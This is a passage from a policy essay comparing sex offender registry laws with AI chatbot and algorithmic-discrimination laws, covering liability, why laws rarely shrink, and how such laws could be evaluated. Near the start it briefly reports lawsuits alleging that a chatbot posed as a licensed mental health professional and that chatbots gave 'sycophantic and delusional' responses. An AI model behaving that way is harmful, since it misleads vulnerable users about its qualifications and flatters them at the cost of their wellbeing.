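Dickinson would prefer that legislators pass few technology laws, because the general law on negligence, defective products and fraud already applies to new machines. He gives the example of a telephone directory that misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". A Georgia court allowed a libel claim, although nobody had meant to insult the shop. Dickinson argues that an AI company can likewise be liable for a chatbot's false statements if it designed the system carelessly or failed to correct a falsehood it knew about.

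Some AI failures are hard to trace to anyone's mistake, but Dickinson argues that courts can already handle such cases. They can presume carelessness when an accident would not normally happen without it, and the company must then show that it took proper care. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly, a court let a case proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the software fault.

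He also argues that new technology laws tend to help the largest companies, which have more at stake than any individual voter and whose expertise legislators rely on. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, a company with 500 million users pays a tenth of a cent per user, while a start-up with 50,000 users pays $10. The American Innovators Network made a similar complaint about the later California bill. The exemption for built-in chatbots also fits Dickinson's argument, because it would have left independent companion apps with duties that Google and Meta could avoid.

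Chatbot lawsuits partly support his first claim. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI before any state had a companion chatbot law. Pennsylvania sued it in May 2026, alleging that one of its chatbots had posed as a licensed mental health professional. Forty-two attorneys general have also warned AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional" responses may break existing consumer protection and children's privacy laws, according to *AI chatbots face rising legal and legislative scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI and Character.AI strengthened their safety policies while facing lawsuits, though new laws were also on the way.

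General law mostly acts after someone has been hurt, and a family must then prove that a chatbot contributed to a suicide that may have had several causes. A successful lawsuit does not guarantee payment either, since Character.AI's maker has filed for bankruptcy. Dickinson suggests private insurance for losses that nobody can be blamed for, but insurance does not prevent deaths. American courts could already punish careless manufacturers in 1937, but the untested elixir still reached the market. Dickinson's elevator example is mixed evidence, because some of the laws he criticises also required safety clutches and automatic doors.

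Dickinson also fears that special laws will push aside older principles. California's law adds its duties to those in other laws, so a family can still sue for negligence, but a company might tell the jury that it displayed every notice the state required.

Fraser and colleagues think the California and New York laws require too little of companies. They want a general duty of care, which would require a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in its users' best interests. Unlike Dickinson, they see a need for a new law, but they too distrust narrow rules and look to old legal ideas such as reasonableness. A general duty would be harder to satisfy with a pop-up message, and it could cover dangers that nobody had thought of when the law passed.

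ITIF objects that such a duty is too vague. Companies afraid of lawsuits might block useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality, which would hurt some of the teenagers the law was supposed to protect. Companies also want to know exactly what they can be sued for. Britain first planned a broad duty of care for online platforms, but under similar pressure it adopted fairly specific rules, and platforms that follow them are protected from liability.

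## Whether such laws can shrink after they pass

A badly drafted duty does less damage if legislators later remove it, but often they don't. The ratchet effect is the tendency of a law or power to expand easily and contract rarely. The economic historian Robert Higgs popularized the idea in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the American government grew. The federal government took on emergency powers in each world war and in the Depression. Afterwards it gave up many of them but never all, partly because officials and beneficiaries defended what was left and partly because the public had got used to it. Dormant powers could also be revived. In 1933 President Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 to stop trade with wartime enemies.

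The law professor William Stuntz argued in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) that legislators and prosecutors both prefer broader criminal laws. Legislators win approval by creating offences, and prosecutors get more charges to bargain with. Legislators can also leave prosecutors to decide when a broad law is too harsh to use. Registration mostly lacks that discretion, because a conviction for a listed offence usually puts someone on the register automatically.

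### The arithmetic of blame

Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to remove 1,000 men from its sex offender register. Each has a 2 per cent chance of committing another sex offence in the rest of his life, about the same as the chance that an ordinary man will ever commit one, and being on the register doesn't change that chance. About 20 of them will then reoffend whether or not the legislature removes them. If it removes them and newspapers report one in ten of those crimes, there is an 86 per cent chance of at least one story about a man it took off the register.

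If the bill fails, the same news story will probably appear about a man on the register, and campaigners can use it to argue for a stricter register. If no crime makes the news, supporters can say that the register is working. A legislator who votes against the bill is therefore fairly safe either way. If the bill had passed, the other 980 people would have found work and housing more easily, but few voters would hear about them.

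Shrinking the law is politically worthwhile only if C is greater than p × B, where C is the credit for the harm avoided, B is the blame for a publicised crime and p is the chance that one happens. In this example p is 0.86 and C is close to zero. The formula leaves out whether the law prevents crime, so it gives the same answer for a useful register and a useless one. Fear of shrinking a register is sometimes justified. Prescott and Rockoff found signs that police registration reduces offences, so taking high-risk people off a police register could lead to more crimes.

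Many people would accept almost no risk of reoffending. Hanson and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which 54 per cent of jurors thought a 1 per cent chance of reoffending justified lifelong civil commitment, which is confinement after a sentence ends. At a 15 per cent chance, 82 per cent thought so. The risk rose fifteenfold while support rose by about half, which looks like probability neglect. About 2 per cent of people convicted of non-sexual crimes commit a sex offence within five years, so a 1 per cent standard, applied evenly, would also confine burglars for life. But the survey asked about confinement, not registration, and 46 per cent of the jurors did not accept the 1 per cent standard, so some people would listen to a legislator who argued for a shorter registry.

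### How the lists kept growing

American registers held almost 900,000 people in 2016, according to Logan, and more than 935,000 by 2021. Part of this growth happens without further votes. If a state adds 1,000 people a year and keeps each on its register for ten years, the register will level off at 10,000 names, ignoring deaths. If legislators then raise the period to 30 years, as North Carolina's did, the register will grow by 1,000 names a year for 20 years, to 30,000, even if the number of crimes doesn't change.

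In December 2010 a Texas Senate committee concluded that sex offender registries do not provide public safety and called for a risk assessment of everyone listed. The state's registry still grew by more than 35 per cent in the five years to June 2016, to almost 88,000 people.

Legislators have also expanded registry laws. Logan lists voyeurism, indecent exposure and possession of child pornography among the offences that can now lead to registration, as can kidnapping and false imprisonment, even when the motive was not sexual. At least three states, Alabama, Florida and South Carolina, require everyone on their registries to register for life. Residence bans sometimes apply to people whose crime did not involve a child. Since 2016, federal law has required some registered people to carry passports that identify them as sex offenders.

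The idea has spread to other crimes. Since 2016, Tennessee has published a list of people convicted of animal abuse. In 2025 it added a public list of repeat domestic violence offenders, under a law named after Savanna Puckett, a sheriff's deputy whose former boyfriend murdered her.

Other harsh penalties of the 1990s have shrunk, so registries could have too. Logan contrasts registration with long mandatory sentences, "three strikes" laws and bans on voting by former prisoners, all of which states have begun to cut back. Cost is one likely reason. Prison is expensive, so a politician who shortens sentences can claim to have saved taxpayers money, and conservative groups such as Right on Crime have campaigned on that basis. A registry is cheap by comparison, and much of its cost falls on the people listed. In the formula, C is therefore larger for prison reform than for registry reform, where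 it is close to zero.

Even doubts from the laws' best-known supporters have had limited effect. Patty Wetterling, Jacob's mother and for years a leading advocate of registration, publicly questioned the laws in 2013. Missouri legislators voted to stop registering juveniles, and Nevada legislators tried to drop a system that ranked people by conviction, but the governor blocked the change in each state.

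### Oregon undoes a court ruling

Oregon's register became harsher in 2025 without any shocking crime to prompt it. A 2013 law had told the state's parole board to sort registered people by their risk of reoffending into three levels, which determine how widely officials notify the public. The board scored people on their risk at release, even when it classified them years later. A man placed in the middle level in 2022 challenged this, and the state's Court of Appeals ruled in his favour in July 2024. Willamette Law Online's *Thomsen v. Board of Parole* (2024) explains that, in the court's view, the 2013 legislature had deliberately told the board to assess present risk. Officials would therefore have had to count the years a person had spent in the community without a new offence, and because risk falls over those years, some people would have moved to lower levels.

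The Oregon legislature took ten months to reverse the ruling. *Senate Bill 1122* (2025) allows the board to consider "exclusively" the risk at release, sentencing or discharge, and it covers people released before it passed. The board may also reclassify anybody it had classified since the ruling on 10 July 2024. An emergency clause brought the law into force at once. The House committee that considered the bill approved it by seven votes to none.

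Shearer (2025), in *SB 1122 A Staff Measure Summary*, gives consistency as the official reason. Under the ruling, two people with the same offence and the same risk at release could be placed in different levels because the board had assessed one of them later. Testimony on the Oregon Legislative Assembly's website adds the board's view that offence-free years should be considered in a later petition for a lower level, as the law already required.

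The complaint about unequal treatment was fair, but the legislature could have met it by counting offence-free years for everybody. Instead, it chose to count them for nobody at first. The resulting rules are also lopsided, because officials can reopen someone's classification on their own initiative after an arrest for a sex crime, but after twenty years without an offence the person has to petition. People in the highest level cannot end their duty to report while they remain in it. The committee discussed accuracy and the board's efficiency, and the summary does not mention a murdered child. This is more like Higgs's account of officials defending an existing practice than like a panic.

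### When registries did shrink

California had required lifetime registration since 1947, and by the 2010s its registry had about 100,000 names. In 2014 a state board of specialists reported that the registry had, in some ways, become counterproductive. According to Logan, the board urged an overhaul based on risk. The legislature changed the law in 2017, and since 2021 adults have had to register for at least ten years, at least 20 years, or life, depending mainly on their crime.

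Two things seem to have made this possible. First, the Los Angeles County district attorney, Jackie Lacey, backed the change, and prosecutors could argue that detectives lost time on a list full of people who posed little danger. Legislators could therefore vote for a shorter list as a way of catching criminals. Second, the law does not remove anyone automatically. Each person must petition a court, and the prosecutor can object, so a judge takes responsibility for each removal. The proposal still nearly failed when it stalled in committee, but its sponsors revived it late in the session by putting it into another bill.

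That sponsor was Scott Wiener, later the author of California's frontier AI bills. In 2019 he proposed another change, so that the registration rules would treat gay and straight young adults convicted of sex with a teenager the same way. He received death threats, and online campaigns accused him of protecting paedophiles. The bill passed in 2020, but the attacks on him show that B was not zero.

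Several states refused to adopt the standards of the Adam Walsh Act of 2006 and gave up part of their federal crime-fighting grants. They objected to the cost and to registering juveniles, which gave governors and legislators a respectable reason to refuse. But refusing a stricter rule is easier than repealing one, and these states kept their existing registries.

Courts have produced the clearest reductions. In *Does v. Snyder* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that Michigan could not apply its harsher rules to people who had committed their crimes before the rules passed. Those rules limited where registered people could live, work and linger. The US Supreme Court had upheld Alaska's register in 2003, but Alaska's law had no such limits. The judges in the Michigan case found that the legislature had added so much to its law that it had become a punishment. Logan cites similar rulings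 in Indiana and Maine, and decisions in Ohio and Pennsylvania that protected juveniles from automatic long-term registration.

Federal judges serve for life, so they can rule for an unpopular group without losing an election, but their power to shrink a law is limited. The Michigan case concerned retroactive punishment, so the ruling did not prevent the state from applying similar rules to future offenders. Michigan later dropped its exclusion zones but kept the public register.

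### California's second chatbot law

AI laws are too new for a thirty-year comparison, but California has already expanded its chatbot rules once. In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed the stricter AB 1064, largely siding with the technology groups that had lobbied on both bills (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). He promised to work on another bill the next year, and legislators held him to that promise.

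| Bill | What happened | Main rules for children |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Newsom signed it in October 2025 | For known minors: a notice, break reminders and limits on sexual content |
| AB 1064 | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 | No companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual conduct |
| AB 2023 | Its supporters shelved it on 30 August 2026 | Much the same as the early version of SB 1119 |
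| SB 1119, "Adam's Law" | Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 | Age checks, risk assessments, parental controls, time limits and audits |

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 1119, asked to move AB 2023 to the inactive file, and the Assembly passed SB 1119 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). The sponsors of the two bills had been working together, so this was not an ordinary defeat for AB 2023. Their announcement, the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, reports that SB 1119 passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. The law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents welcomed it.

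Legislators more than doubled the rules before anyone could know whether the first set had worked, which fits a ratchet. SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, and LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that Padilla introduced the second bill 47 days later, on 17 February. Companies' first yearly reports under SB 243 are not due until July 2027, the same month that most duties under the new law begin.

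But the first law had faults that were clear from its text. It protected minors only if a company knew their age, and its limits on sexual content could miss a written role-play. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that companies must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. They must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot and submit to independent audits. According to its sponsors, the law also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play and excessive flattery. These additions repaired known gaps. The Adam Walsh Act, by contrast, made states rank people by crime, which predicted risk poorly in Michigan. A law that only grows may still be improving, so growth alone is poor evidence of a panic.

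Companies accepted much of this. A coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed AB 2023 unless legislators amended it, but called it an important step in the right direction. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported Adam's Law. As of June, SB 1119 built on the framework in the ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had dropped, according to *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee heard more resistance from TechNet, which complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243.

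The bill also became milder before it passed. The June version would have required a company to tell a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of serious harm. Eichen and Leong report that under the final law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm can either notify the parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

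Users bear some of the remaining burden. When someone opens a chatbot app, the phone's operating system will send it the user's age bracket, so most adults will have little to do. People who use a chatbot in a web browser may have to do more. The state's proposed rules allow companies to estimate age from a face or check an identity document, but not to rely on the age a user gives. Adults who refuse these checks may get the version built for children.

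Newsom signed Adam's Law with 12 other bills on children's safety online. One of those 12 will require social media companies to either remove "addictive" features, such as infinite scroll, for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged him to veto that bill, arguing that it would amount to a ban and cut young people off from essential information.

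### Colorado's law shrinks before it starts

Colorado, by contrast, narrowed its law against algorithmic discrimination. When Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, he asked legislators to amend it because he thought its compliance rules were too complex. In a special session, legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and they later replaced it. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the original will never take effect, so nobody will find out whether it would have reduced discrimination.

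Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change to heavy pressure from industry and a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the Act while the court considered xAI's request to block it. The federal government was also putting pressure on Colorado. President Trump's December 2025 order against "onerous" state AI laws had singled out the state's law as an example.

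The replacement passed in two weeks. Senators introduced it on 1 May 2026 and Polis signed it on 14 May, after votes of 34 to 1 and 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). New Jersey took three months to pass Megan's Law. Legislatures can evidently act quickly without public outrage, although a draft of the Colorado bill had been public since March.

The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, along with the required risk programmes and impact assessments, but it keeps rights for individuals. When software contributes to someone being rejected for a job or loan, that person must get an explanation within 30 days and can ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to review the decision. Companies must provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the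 law, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

Lobbying does not fully explain this change. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), an analysis from a project that tracks state AI bills, reports that the governor's working group, which included consumer organisations as well as technology companies and investors, supported the draft unanimously. The final law also shortened the draft's 90-day period for correcting violations. Robert Rodriguez, the senator who had led the original Act, sponsored its replacement. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he said of the first version, "It was pretty aggressive."

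Colorado legislators gave companies relief on hiring software, but in the same session they passed new AI rules in other areas. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, lists limits on AI in psychotherapy and a new law on chatbots that talk to minors, with rules on sexual content, suicide prevention and parental controls. Polis vetoed a bill against using people's personal data to set individual prices and wages.

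The European Union has delayed most of the duties its AI Act places on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies had complained about the burden, and the technical standards they needed were late. When the European Parliament backed the delay, it also backed a new ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people.

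Courts have cut back California's laws on election deepfakes. In July 2024 Musk shared a parody video in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice insulted her, and Newsom promised within days to make such videos illegal. He signed several bills that September, and the video's maker, Christopher Kohls, sued. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the laws. The judge found that one, on deceptive election material, violated free speech. The other would have required large platforms to remove or label such material, which conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts.

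### Who would thank a legislator for cutting the law?

These cases suggest an explanation, but it is untested and inferred from a handful of laws. Registered people have no lobby that politicians need to please, so a legislator who shortens the list gets almost no credit. AI companies do have such a lobby, and they can supply the missing C in the formula through campaign money, the promise of jobs or an end to complaints, while victims known to the public supply B.

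| Law | Who would give credit for cutting it | Who would give blame | Direction so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offender registries | Almost nobody | Victims' families, voters and the press | Mostly growth |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Employers and AI companies | Few people who know that software harmed them | Legislators cut it |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | Companies | Few people who know that software harmed them | Legislators delayed them |
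| California's chatbot rules | Some AI companies | Bereaved parents | Growth, with concessions to companies |

If this is right, laws that burden users are less likely to shrink than laws that burden companies. An adult who has to scan an identity card, or a teenager who loses access to a chatbot, is in some ways like a person on a sex offender registry, because each suffers a separate loss that few others notice. The comparison is loose, since the burden on chatbot users is tiny compared with registration, and far more people bear it. Those users could become a political force if age checks annoyed enough of them.

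The California and Colorado chatbot laws count against this explanation, because legislators passed them even though they burden companies heavily. Sympathetic victims may matter more than lobbying. CAID finds that successful AI bills in Colorado tended to involve well-defined harms with identifiable victims and not to provoke a strong reaction from industry. Because these two conditions often occur together, it is hard to tell which matters more. California's law doesn't help distinguish them, since OpenAI supported it. A clean test would be a child-safety law that all the large AI companies opposed.

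Timing may also explain these early retreats. Colorado's Act and the EU's high-risk rules had not taken effect when legislators weakened them, so nobody could blame a later case of discrimination on the loss of a protection people had never had. If this explanation is right, AI laws will become harder to cut once they are in force, whoever bears the burden, and the early retreats are weak evidence of what will happen over the next thirty years.

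The lobbying explanation could be proved wrong fairly soon. If it is right, California's legislators will delay or trim the audits and risk assessments in Adam's Law before they loosen its age checks. If they instead drop the age checks and keep the audits even though the whole industry objects, the explanation is wrong. It would also be weaker if several states shortened their sex offender registers by ordinary votes, with no court order and no support from police or prosecutors.

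Colorado's law gives companies a general right to 60 days to correct a violation. That right expires on 1 January 2030, so the law will become stricter unless legislators act. If the lobbying explanation is correct, they will extend the right before then.

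## Whether anyone checks if the laws work

Colorado's expiry date will make legislators reconsider one part of their law by 2030, but they won't know whether the law has reduced discrimination unless somebody collects evidence, preferably starting before it takes effect. Most of the research on sex offender registries came after every state had one.

### Registries first, research later

The Washington State Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP), which does research for the state's legislature, published one of the first evaluations in 1995, when Washington's notification law was five years old. This was the small study that found quicker arrests but no fewer reoffenders. Congress passed the federal Megan's Law a year later.

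An Iowa study followed in 2000. Zgoba and Mitchell report that 3 per cent of its 233 registered offenders committed a new sex offence in about four years, compared with 3.5 per cent of 201 offenders from before the registry. That is about seven people in each group, too few to show whether the registry reduced reoffending.

| Year | Laws | Research |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Washington begins notification | |
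| 1995 | | WSIPP compares 90 offenders with 90 others |
| 1996 | Federal Megan's Law | |
| By 1999 | Every state has registration and notification | |
| 2000 | | Iowa study |
| 2005 | | WSIPP studies 8,359 offenders |
| 2006 | Adam Walsh Act | |
| 2008 | | Minnesota and New Jersey studies |
| 2009 | | WSIPP pools seven studies |
| 2021 | Registers hold over 935,000 people | Zgoba and Mitchell pool 18 studies |

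When Congress tightened the sex offender registry rules in July 2006, at most three of the 18 studies that Zgoba and Mitchell later pooled had been published. The other 15 date from 2008 or later.

Drake and Aos (2009) pooled seven studies of these laws for WSIPP in *Does Sex Offender Registration and Notification Reduce Crime?*, twelve years before Zgoba and Mitchell published what they describe as the first meta-analysis. Drake and Aos also found no statistically significant effect on reoffending, but called their conclusion tentative because three of the studies were small and the results varied widely. Researchers can easily miss a state report that never appeared in a journal, and legislators in other states probably miss such reports more often.

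Governments paid for some of this work. Washington State used its own Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP), and the National Institute of Justice funded evaluations in New Jersey and South Carolina, both published after the Adam Walsh Act. Legislators seldom acted on the findings. The clearest exception is California's 2017 reform, which followed a report by the state's own specialists. Washington may be a smaller exception. In 2005 WSIPP published research suggesting that the state's three notification levels did not match offenders' risk well, and in April 2009 the committee that recommends the levels switched to two standard risk scores. Drake and Aos do not say that the research prompted the change.

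### An institute that works for a legislature

Washington's legislature created WSIPP in 1983. Legislators, officials from the governor's office and university representatives sit on its board. Legislators can order a study, and the board can accept work from other public bodies. The 2009 request came from the Sex Offender Policy Board, which the legislature had set up a year earlier to coordinate how the state manages sex offenders and assess the results.

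The institute's board approved the contract on 1 June 2009, and the report is dated the same month. The staff looked for every American evaluation from the previous 20 years, including unpublished ones, since journals may prefer studies that find an effect. They kept the nine studies that had a credible comparison, only two of which concerned Washington's own law. Small states can therefore learn a good deal from other states' experience at little cost, provided somebody has done the original studies.

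WSIPP also corrected its own 2005 study, which had found significantly fewer sex offences after the notification law changed. When Drake and Aos re-analysed the data to allow for the general fall in crime, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. An agency that had to defend the law might not have run that check.

The institute then estimates a policy's cost and the dollar value of any change in crime, repeating the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain figures. WSIPP's *Sex offender registration and community notification* estimates that registries produce a net loss of $1,876 per registered person, in 2023 dollars, with a 30 per cent chance that the benefits exceed the costs. Running the register accounts for only $429 of the loss. About two-thirds comes from a slight estimated rise in crime, which could easily be due to chance.

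This estimate is less decisive than it looks because it leaves out any deterrent effect on people who are not registered, which the institute could not put a value on. It also leaves out the burden on registered people and their families. WSIPP updated its cost methods in December 2024 but last reviewed the research on registries in November 2016, so even a legislature with its own evaluators can end up relying on ten-year-old evidence.

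### The review that Congress asked for

In 2018 Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, which had a built-in review. Parents of trafficked girls had sued Backpage, the largest American website for sex advertisements, and lost because a 1996 law protects websites from liability for what users post. FOSTA removed part of that protection, made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution, and let victims claim damages in the more serious cases. The House passed it by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2.

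Section 8 required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to report on the damages and restitution that victims had received, but not on whether sex trafficking had fallen. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) covered damages and restitution, as well as prosecutions. By March 2021, prosecutors had brought one case under the Act's provision on serious violations and had not asked for restitution in it. One person had sued for damages, and a court had dismissed the suit. Prosecutors told GAO that the law was still new and that older laws on racketeering and money laundering worked well.

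GAO could not separate the Act's effect on the market for commercial sex from the effect of closing Backpage, which federal authorities had seized on 6 April 2018, five days before the Act became law. It found that the two events together led many website owners to move their operations abroad and scattered buyers and sellers across many smaller sites. The FBI found it much harder to identify victims and traffickers, partly because Backpage had usually answered legal requests for information and foreign sites often did not. Craigslist users had similarly moved to Backpage in 2010, when Craigslist closed its "adult" section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general.

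Critics of the Act have claimed more than GAO found. A press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren, Lawmakers Introduce Bill, Send Letter Urging Study* (2024), describes the GAO report as confirming that the law "only made it more difficult" to investigate trafficking. GAO had attributed the difficulty to both the law and the seizure, and tied the FBI's loss mostly to the seizure. The press release also cites a survey in which 440 sex workers reported that the Act had exposed them to more violence, partly because they could no longer screen clients online. Their accounts deserve a proper study, which a survey by a group that opposes the law can't replace.

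Warren and Ro Khanna, a California congressman, have tried to get that study through a bill that would order a federal investigation of the Act's effects on sex workers' health and safety and on trafficking cases, with a report within a year. According to Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine, the first House version had 19 co-sponsors, the second, in 2022, had 13, and neither advanced. The sponsors introduced the bill again on 17 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and unfinished bills lapsed.

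Congress passed the Act in less than a year with almost no opposition, but nobody could get a vote on studying its effects. Section 8 is partly to blame for the lack of evidence, because it called for a report on restitution, which was bound to contain little about trafficking. By the time the report appeared, it was too late to collect data from before the Act for comparison. Congress could have requested figures on trafficking and sex workers' safety in 2018, before anything had changed.

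### Review clauses in AI laws

Several AI laws require some kind of review, but most of these reviews would not measure the harm that justified the law.

| Law or proposal | What someone must review | Would it show whether harm fell? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The whole Act by August 2029, then every four years | Possibly, but the required topics are mostly about enforcement |
| California's SB 53 | Yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, and yearly advice on definitions | Partly, through incident counts |
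| California's SB 243 | Yearly counts of crisis referrals | No |
| Virginia's proposal | The quality of the data after one year | Not by itself |
| SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in Congress | Chatbots' effects on minors' mental health over four years | Perhaps, but not the effect of the Act |

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also requires the European Commission to check every year whether the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. The full review must pay particular attention to matters such as the resources of national regulators, the fines they have imposed and the state of technical standards. These are sensible things to check, but most high-risk duties now start in December 2027, so the first full review will have at most 20 months of experience to draw on, and a year or less for AI built into regulated products.

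Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of serious AI incidents every year from 2027. The state's technology department must also advise each year on whether the law's definitions still fit, which could keep the law from becoming outdated. The incident count will be hard to interpret at first, because a rise could mean that AI has become more dangerous or that companies have become better at noticing and reporting incidents. An outside count, perhaps from security researchers, would help distinguish between the two.

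JCOTS proposes that any chatbot law in Virginia include what it calls legislative learning. After one year, the commission would report on the risk assessments, incident reports and user complaints produced under the law, and suggest improvements. It also proposes that the state's mental health department begin collecting data on crises linked to digital products, which could eventually be used to measure harm. The two failed Virginia bills already contained useful reporting requirements. The Senate bill would have given companies 15 days to report a death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency linked to a chatbot, and the House bill would have required quarterly figures on referrals to mental health services.

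The federal SAFE BOTs Act would pay for a much longer study, but it would also block states from passing laws on the same matters. That would remove the differences between states that let researchers measure a law's effects.

Sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, are rare in AI law. Utah wrote one into its 2024 law on disclosing the use of AI, which would have expired in May 2025. Legislators narrowed the disclosure rules that spring and extended the law to July 2027. The deadline led them to reopen the law, which almost never happened with registry laws, but it did not by itself require anyone to find out whether the disclosures had helped people.

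### What auditors found in New York City

The most thoroughly checked AI law so far is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers bias in hiring software and took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity. If a tool selects 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it depends on publicity, as the Toxics Release Inventory does.

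Very few employers published audits. Only 19 appeared in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although, according to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies used automated systems in hiring.

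Those gaps do not prove that employers broke the law. The law covers only software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, which the city defines as relying on the software alone, giving it more weight than anything else or letting it overrule people. An employer that decides its software merely advises a recruiter does not have to publish an audit. When an employer publishes no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

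The city was meant to find out which. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, reported on how the city's consumer agency had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The agency mostly waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency, so a low number of complaints was little evidence that companies were complying. The agency found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

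The law also led some employers to stop using the tools altogether, even though the city was not yet enforcing it, Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This helped applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the software were fairer, which no one has measured. The checks on Local Law 144 have been good at establishing whether employers comply and whether the city enforces the law, but they don't show whether hiring in New York has become less biased. That may be impossible to establish now, because nobody recorded how biased hiring was before July 2023.

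Australia may do better at checking its social media age limit. Since 10 December 2025 platforms such as Instagram and TikTok have had to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and the law requires an independent review within two years. The government announced in January 2026 that platforms had shut off 4.7 million accounts. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so the total must include many duplicate or little-used accounts. The figure is good evidence that the companies acted, but it doesn't show whether children are happier or where they went instead. Because the limit began everywhere on the same day, the reviewers can't compare one Australian state with another. They could compare children just under 16 with those just over 16, although friends of different ages influence each other.

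### How to test a chatbot law

American chatbot laws are easier to evaluate in one respect, because about 15 states have them and the laws take effect on different dates. Researchers can compare the change in states with a law to the change in states without one, a method called difference-in-differences. If testers sent chatbots messages about self-harm, and the share of acceptable answers rose by 18 percentage points in states with a new law and by 12 in the others, the estimated effect of the law would be 6 points.

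The method assumes that the two groups of states would have changed in the same way without the law. Nobody can observe that, but testers can check whether the groups were following similar trends before the law starts, which requires several rounds of testing. Most duties under Adam's Law in California begin in July 2027, so there is still time for those rounds.

Staggered start dates can produce wrong estimates, though. Suppose one state's law improves answers by 5 points in its first year and 5 more in its second. Another state's law starts a year later and also improves answers by 5 points in its first year. Both states improve by 5 points that year, so a researcher who uses the first state as the comparison will conclude that the later law had no effect, although both laws are working. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing states with new laws only with states that have no law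 yet. Accurate start dates are therefore important, but earlier researchers could not agree on when most states' sex offender registries had begun.

A more serious problem is that a company may change its chatbot everywhere in response to one state's law. Teenagers in Virginia, which has no chatbot law, would then get the same protection as teenagers in Oregon, and comparing the two states would show no effect even if the law had helped. Testers can check for this first by sending the same messages from both states. If the answers match, they need another comparison. California's first law protects known minors, so they could compare accounts registered to 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds, much as Carr compared people on either side of a registration date. They could also compare covered chatbots with exempt ones.

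Most people would want to measure deaths, but deaths are far too rare to show whether a law works. Roughly five in every 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 17 die by suicide each year. Washington State has about 800,000 people that age, so that rate would mean about 40 such deaths a year, and chance alone would usually put the number between 28 and 52. Suppose chatbots contribute to one in 20 of these deaths, or two a year, and a law prevents one of those two. To have a four in five chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need more than 600 years of data before the law and as many after it.

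If every state passed the same law on the same day, the researcher would still need about 15 years of data both before and after it, and would have no states without the law for comparison. With a more realistic two years before and two years after in Washington alone, the researcher could detect only a fall of about 40 per cent or more. A legislature that judged its chatbot law by the number of suicides would not learn whether the law worked, and supporters or opponents could claim any chance rise or fall as proof.

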